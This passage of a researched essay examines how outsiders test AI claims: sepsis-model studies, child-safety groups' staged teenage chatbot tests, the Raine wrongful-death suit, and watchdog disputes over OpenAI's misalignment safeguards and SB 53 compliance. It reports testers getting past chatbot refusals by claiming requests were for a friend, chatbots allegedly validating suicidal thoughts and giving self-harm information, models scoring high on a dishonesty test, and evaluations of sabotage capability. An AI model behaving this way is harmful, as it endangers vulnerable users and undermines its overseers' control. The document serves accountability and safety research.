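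The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. The Wong team therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model misses all of them, its sensitivity there falls from 60 to about 42 per cent.

None of the three studies measured whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested it might. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after a health system introduced alerts based on the original version. But staff who are looking harder for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more of them survive. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations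 with 731 hospitals had the new one.

### Who can run such a test

These researchers were only loosely outsiders, because their employers were Epic's customers. Epic told Jercich that customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and Dutta and colleagues confirm that customers can read how Epic developed version 2. The public does not have this access. The researchers did not need to see the model's code to test it. For the study of predictions before treatment, they "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), because the software had already scored every patient during ordinary care. The hospital therefore had a complete set of real cases, including those the model missed, whereas someone testing a chatbot through its public interface has to invent cases.

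Hospital records can miss cases of sepsis, however. As the Wong team applied Sepsis-3, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor had missed, the study would count the alert as false.

Patients can't do this kind of research themselves. A patient can request her own record, but one record doesn't show how often the model fails. Outside researchers usually can't recheck the published results, because privacy rules keep the records inside the hospital. Tuttle and colleagues, for example, could not release their data.

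Small hospitals have the records to test the model but too few sepsis cases to measure its sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and sepsis in 3 per cent of them would see about 60 cases. If the model caught 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 23 to 46 per cent. The hospital would also need someone who could do the analysis. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, looked for outside tests of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They included 22 studies covering 34 sites, according to TechTarget.

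It isn't clear whether Epic's contracts limit what customers may publish about the model. Any such limits didn't stop Michigan from publishing results that Epic disputed, or other hospitals from publishing their own results later. But large university hospitals are valuable customers with their own lawyers, so a small hospital might be more reluctant to publish a critical result even if its contract allowed it.

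## Parents and child-safety groups against chatbot makers

Nobody outside an AI company can compare thousands of teenagers' chatbot conversations with what happened to those teenagers, because the company stores the conversations and the effects appear in homes, schools and hospitals. A hospital can make that kind of comparison between sepsis predictions and its own patients. Child-safety groups instead opened accounts as imaginary teenagers and recorded the chatbots' replies. Some parents found real conversations on a dead child's phone and sued.

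### What the companies promised

OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Its published Model Spec, which describes how its models are supposed to behave, includes a rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. By October 2026 OpenAI had added default safeguards for under-18s, parental controls and reminders to take a break. It claimed that 90 per cent of teenage users turned to ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or getting things done (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*).

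Meta told Education Week (2025) that it trained its chatbots not to have age-inappropriate discussions with teenagers about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to direct them to expert help. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, accepted children from age 13 and said it gave them a separate, more cautious model.

Outsiders can test most of these promises with an ordinary account, but they would need OpenAI's usage logs to check the 90 per cent figure. Testing also can't show whether a bad reply results from a fault or from company policy. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages.

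### Adults posing as teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful online content, registered three ChatGPT accounts with an age of 13. They posed as one child who was depressed, one who was fixated on losing weight, and one who wanted to try drink and drugs. ChatGPT did not verify their age or ask for proof of a parent's permission. The researchers asked 20 prepared questions as each child, in conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation. They judged that 45 of the 60 questions produced harmful answers, meaning ones that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

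They then sent each question 20 times through OpenAI's API, which software developers use. The centre's researchers read all 1,200 replies and labelled 638 of them, or 53 per cent, as harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. Nearly half of the harmful replies also suggested a way to continue, such as a more personalised plan.

The 53 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a different list of 60 could have given a very different result. Twenty-four of the questions produced no harmful replies. The other 36 produced all 638, and 89 per cent of the replies to those questions were harmful. The centre's questions ranged from ones that a health leaflet might answer to requests for help that no responsible adult would give a child. The test also did not prove that the 24 were safe to ask, because by the rule of three, 20 harmless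 replies to a question are compatible with a failure rate of about 15 per cent.

The API requests did not go through the three teenage accounts either, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT treated a user who had given her age as 13. The recorded conversations are better evidence, and a higher proportion of their answers were harmful. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then produced detailed, personalised plans for it, according to PBS. After seeing the report, OpenAI said its work was ongoing.

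The parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) and the Heat Initiative, another campaign group, tested Character.AI. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 of its characters. They used accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17, according to The Center Square's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

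This result is harder to interpret than the ChatGPT one because the number of incidents per hour depends on how fast the tester types and where she steers the conversation, and because the groups' own researchers decided what counted as harmful. But almost anyone would consider it a failure for an adult character to flirt with a child, and one case would have been enough to justify a complaint. Character.AI said that two celebrity chatbots in the report had been created by users and that it had removed them. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Several families were already suing the company by then, so the test was only one of the pressures on it.

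Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, has tested a wider range of products. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told a Senate hearing that the group used accounts modelled on teenagers and worked with Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. The group's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had already concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI or similar companion apps.

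In November 2025 Common Sense Media turned to general-purpose chatbots. *Fundamentally Unsafe*, by Harrison Dupré, reported that experts using teenage test accounts sent ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI thousands of messages suggesting mental distress. Common Sense Media (2025) acknowledged that the companies had improved their handling of explicit talk about suicide and self-harm. But the chatbots still missed less obvious signs of mental illness and performed much worse in long conversations.

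Meta objected that the test had taken place before it introduced important updates. This is a reasonable complaint when software changes every few weeks, but such frequent changes also mean that parents can't rely on last month's results, good or bad. In a later assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress" in making the chatbot safer for teenagers, but found that it still became less safe as conversations got longer. The organisation had also worked with OpenAI on guidance for families, so it is hard to dismiss as a hostile critic.

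### What a staged conversation can prove

None of these tests measured how often chatbots harm real teenagers. The testers were adults who knew which subjects to raise and kept going when the chatbot refused. Most teenagers probably ask about homework most of the time, and a harmful reply doesn't always lead to harm. The 53 per cent figure, even if accurate, is a percentage of the centre's questions rather than of teenagers' conversations.

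The groups had a good answer to this. They were mainly disputing claims about safeguards, and one recorded failure can refute such a claim, whoever was typing. The false excuses don't make the test invalid either. A 13-year-old could easily think of saying that a question was for a friend, so a safeguard that fails when given this excuse is not much use.

This answer works less well when the developer qualifies its claim. OpenAI's spokesman told McLaughlin that "no system can be perfect", and a few recorded failures are consistent with that statement. To show that a system fails too often, outsiders need to know how it responds to ordinary users in trouble, and those conversations are private.

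### Adam Raine's chat logs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which filled more than 3,000 pages when printed. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024.

The Raines could read how ChatGPT had responded to one boy over seven months, including what it wrote after he had confided in it many times. No child-safety group had a comparable record. The centre's 1,200 API replies answered separate questions, and its longest recorded conversations lasted about two hours.

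On 26 August 2025, Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also claim that it eventually gave him practical information about ending his life.

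The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't show what Adam would have done without it or what OpenAI's staff knew. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). According to the complaint, the systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Testing that allegation properly requires internal records, which the family could seek only by suing.

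The Raines also used published documents when they amended their complaint in October 2025 to argue that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules. The company's early guidelines had required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 it replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation. One argument for the change is that a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. But the change also made the quality of the model's later replies much more important.

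On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company acknowledged that its protections worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke the rules. Common Sense Media's testers found the same weakness that autumn. The admission doesn't prove that this happened to Adam, but OpenAI can hardly dismiss the idea as speculation by his parents' lawyers.

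### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT by using it while under 18 without a parent's permission and by bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

The parents have to prove causation, so Adam's history matters a great deal. The reminders help OpenAI less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then supply the dangerous information anyway, as the Associated Press saw in the staged conversations. The argument about permission may help OpenAI somewhat in court, but the company was not checking for permission when the centre's researchers signed up that summer.

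OpenAI also accused the family of quoting the logs selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The seal protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from judging which side has described the conversations fairly. The family also lost some of its own privacy by suing. OpenAI's lawyers asked for a list of the people who had attended Adam's memorial service, a request the family's lawyers called harassment.

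By then other families had gone to court with their own logs. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others so that one judge could manage the cases. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. The order suspended all 12 cases until the courts assigned that judge, and barred the families from asking a court to force OpenAI to hand over documents in the meantime. OpenAI had already asked for a suspension, which the order made unnecessary.

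Grouping the cases did not decide whether any of the claims were true, and it left open some basic legal questions, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) sets out. American product-liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If the judge agrees that it is a service, the families could lose their product-liability claims without a jury considering the logs.

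An earlier case gives them some encouragement but no firm precedent. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the chatbot's design proceed. The National Law Review reads that ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. The case settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

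A verdict about social media may be more useful. OpenAI could rely on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, or on the constitutional right to free speech. Meta and YouTube tried both arguments after a California jury found them liable for harming a young user. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because there was evidence that the platform's design had harmed her, whatever content she had seen, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot, which writes the content itself.

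Parents continued to file new cases. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). When KQED published the interview on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

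### OpenAI's estimates and Adler's demand

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published some of the figures that outsiders had lacked. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

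The estimates cover adults as well as teenagers, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis. The quality of the replies still matters a great deal, because if ChatGPT dealt well with 99 per cent of the 1.2 million, it would fail 12,000 people every week.

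OpenAI did not publish that failure rate. It said its latest model gave unsatisfactory replies 65 to 80 per cent less often than before, depending on the subject. But a 65 per cent reduction could be from 20 bad replies in every hundred to seven, or from two to fewer than one. The company also reported that the new model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Like the difficult conversations in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, these tests don't measure how often the model fails with real users.

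Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI before he left in 2024, objected in the *New York Times* the next day. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would therefore relax some restrictions and allow erotica for age-verified adults. Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had mitigated these issues. He pointed out that it had published how common these crises were but not the rates for earlier months, and called for regular reports so the public could see whether the rates were falling.

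Adler was right that one month's figures can't show an improvement. Regular reports of the same figures would not be quite enough either, because the share of users in distress could fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an influx of people who want help with spreadsheets. OpenAI would also need to publish how often ChatGPT responded badly to users in crisis, using the same definition each time. It could let an outside group check a sample of the conversations, with names removed. OpenAI already has the data. The main obstacle is privacy, but hospital researchers protect patients' privacy when they publish a sepsis model's error rates.

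### Nine states sue

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and other companies, demanding better safeguards and more testing. They cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also named Altman as a defendant and alleged that the company had concealed serious risks, suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived the people of Florida. In April, he had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI denies any connection between its products and those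 allegations. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a judge returned the civil case to state court in September, after it had been in federal court for part of the summer.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. To show that OpenAI's public image was misleading, they cite the age rating it claimed for its app and an allegedly broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

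The states are seeking fines and orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims, and some want it to delete data about minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

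The outsiders' evidence is better suited to a consumer-protection case than to a wrongful-death case. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT helped cause one boy's death. To prove deception, a state generally has to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead people. Similarly, the NAACP could sue xAI over a missing permit without proving that the turbines had made anyone ill. A recording of ChatGPT giving dangerous advice to a 13-year-old's account bears directly on whether it was fair to call the product safe. OpenAI can reply that "safe" is too vague to be a factual promise, and that it has always admitted that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The states have also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which requires them to prove harm.

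Eight of the nine state lawsuits were filed in October and share lawyers and long identical passages, so the nine are not separate confirmations of the same danger. The eight also cite the families' wrongful-death cases, which are themselves unproven. No court had ruled on the allegations when the states filed. Unlike the child-safety groups, the attorneys general can use the courts to demand OpenAI's internal records, which might show how often ChatGPT failed real teenagers and what the company's staff knew about it.

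## OpenAI's published safety policies and the Midas Project

The Midas Project, an American non-profit, works mainly from the safety policies that AI companies publish because, unlike the attorneys general, it cannot demand OpenAI's internal records. It tracks changes to these policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower and compares the policies with what the companies report when they release a model. In February and September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, both times relying mainly on documents that anyone could download.

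The Midas Project describes itself as a watchdog that monitors technology companies and counters "corporate propaganda". On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, its founder, Tyler Johnston, discussed using the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs against AI companies. He is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, but his bias matters less here than it would in a health survey or a staged conversation, because readers can look up the passages he cites.

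### What SB 53 requires

Before California enacted SB 53, an AI company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments. It may not make misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer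 decides most of what goes into the framework, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework or makes misleading statements about compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The NAACP could sue xAI itself because the Clean Air Act allows private lawsuits, but under SB 53 the Midas Project can only complain and hope that the attorney general acts. Whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates against them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

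The state also receives information that the public never sees. Large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally and report serious safety incidents. The bill text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which was still in the version that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined that August.

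*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind it. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the evaluation part of this system. (One of its writers now works for the state agency that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

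### Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The February dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capability that defines each danger level, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards it calls for. One safeguard for High cyber capability reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment", or wide use of the model inside OpenAI. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

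Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had alleged OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI had already conceded part of this in the system card. It was monitoring how its own staff used Codex, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

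OpenAI responded that its framework did not require the safeguards for this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on harm, not the one on safeguards. OpenAI had warned there that a model with both abilities might get past its monitoring and leave the company unable to control other risks. If the safeguards exist to prevent that harm, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. In the framework, OpenAI also calls its lists of safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to start from the plausible ways a harm could happen. OpenAI's reading is therefore a reasonable account of why the rule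 exists.

It is a less convincing account of what the rule requires. The entry on safeguards contains a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy, and OpenAI could easily have added one. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument OpenAI can make that its protection against misalignment is good enough. If the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, it could have made that case in a written safeguards report for its Safety Advisory Group. Nothing in the framework suggests that lack of autonomy removes the need for the report.

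The entry on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. It calls for a misalignment report on any model that is High or Critical in one of the areas OpenAI tracks. Taken literally, this would cover every High model, including ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025. But OpenAI could reply that the entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler agreed with him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

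Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence holds only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admitted it had no robust test for that. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown the ability in substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led on benchmarks of autonomous work.

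The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But in a test by the security firm Irregular, it solved none of the challenges, which required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that this might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

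None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which includes tricking people when an attack requires it. But OpenAI applied different standards to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability, even though it did not consider its tests robust.

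California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned the same safeguard again in July, during an argument over whether OpenAI's models had passed the company's Critical threshold.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

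The new policy covers four categories of risk and describes tiers of danger numbered one to three. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to give tiers for three releases: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards did not mention the tiers and had no sections for the four categories.

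The policy is vaguer than Forlini's description of it, which says that OpenAI committed to assigning every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews them when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier. Its staff could have assigned tiers to all three models and kept them private without contradicting the policy, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

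The omission matters more in some categories than others, because OpenAI still published results under the Preparedness Framework. The table compares the two policies.

| Category | Tiers defined | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | High matches tier 2, Critical matches tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | The same, for chemical and biological risks only |
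| Harmful manipulation | No | None |
| Loss of control | Yes, but mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement covers part of it |

OpenAI reused much of the wording on cyber capability. When it declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it left out the tier number, but this was a fairly minor fault because a reader could work out that it meant tier 3. There was no tier for manipulation.

The Midas Project had a better case on loss of control, which means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote without qualification that it estimates the severity and probability of this risk. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. SB 53 requires the report on each new model to summarise the results of such assessments. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and published no result, it may have broken the law regardless of what it promised about tiers. It could reply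 that a system card can include relevant evidence under another heading, as the GPT-5.3-Codex card did with Apollo's tests for sabotage and deception.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The reply did not address the missing results on loss of control. California can penalise a company for not following the framework it designated under SB 53, even if the company considers another policy more important.

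If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, a small penalty for a company that Gallagher values at $730 billion. In August OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to watch for models that try to break into other organisations' systems during training or testing. That proposal would address a different problem from the one the Midas Project raised.

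### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The Midas Project has made similar comparisons for other developers. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer on hard problems. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations and found no reason to hold the update back.

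Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score much higher when it gets more time to think. Which model Deep Think used also makes little difference, since Google's rule depends on performance, not on the underlying model. Google's second answer would satisfy the rule if true, but outsiders had no published results to check it against.

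xAI made a clearer promise. In August 2025 it published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have violated that law. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just within the limit.

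xAI's rule was much easier to check than OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards because it set a numerical threshold. Since 71.9 is more than 50, the only argument was about whether the rule covered coding models.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines risk tiers but does not tie them to binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

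Neither change was a violation, since SB 53 lets companies write modest frameworks and does not bind them to voluntary ones. OpenAI adopted a similar two-document arrangement in May. Companies can put their detailed commitments in a policy the law doesn't enforce, which limits how much a watchdog can achieve by catching violations.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for the revision. He wrote that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But any company that judges its own models has the same incentive, which is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

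### Contradictions and false results

Comparing a company's documents can expose contradictions, but it can't establish whether a published test result is true. Nothing in xAI's documents shows that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent on MASK. An outsider could pay for access to the model and rerun the public part of that test, but she couldn't repeat the internal expert judgements that OpenAI cited on long-range autonomy.

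A company could also test a model badly but describe the results consistently, and the Midas Project would find nothing wrong. Quality Control Systems Corp., for example, found the errors in the Autosteer figure only after it obtained the mileage data. A contradiction also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex may have behaved well inside OpenAI without the disputed safeguards.

### Grades for nine companies

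The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index applies close reading to the whole industry. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from published documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in each area. The institute published the average grades but kept individual reviewers' grades confidential. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

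| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
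| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | No |

OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, although it now had the highest score for risk assessment.

One can object that the index partly grades companies on how much they disclose. The institute attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its transparency. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, one of which is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and all nine got at least as high a grade for information sharing as for risk assessment. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would do badly.

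This objection has limits. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Four of the indicators use safety benchmarks from outside organisations, so a company can't improve those results by publishing better documents. Marking a company down for secrecy is also reasonable, because the public can't rely on tests it knows nothing about. The grades are a fair guide to which companies give outsiders something to check, but a weaker one to which has the safest models.

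The panel also overlaps with OpenAI's critics. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in February. The institute averages the reviewers' grades, so she could not have determined OpenAI's result alone.

### Subpoenas to non-profits

Encode and the Midas Project had both clashed with OpenAI before SB 53 took effect. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including these two. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Courts let the parties to a lawsuit demand relevant documents from outsiders as well as from each other.

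The requests went well beyond Musk. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others the Midas Project had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena to his home, and that it asked for his private communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

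Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in October 2025 that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Those were legitimate questions about an organisation that had joined the case, but they do not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill. Kwon's explanation was also weaker for the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief and denied taking money from Musk.

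The Raines hope to use the same power to get OpenAI's internal records, but here OpenAI used it against its critics. Even a legitimate request requires them to pay a lawyer and search years of messages. A request for their contacts with former employees may also discourage insiders from talking to them. But the Midas Project didn't need confidential sources to compare published policies, and it made both of its allegations under SB 53 after receiving the subpoena.

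## The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits that followed

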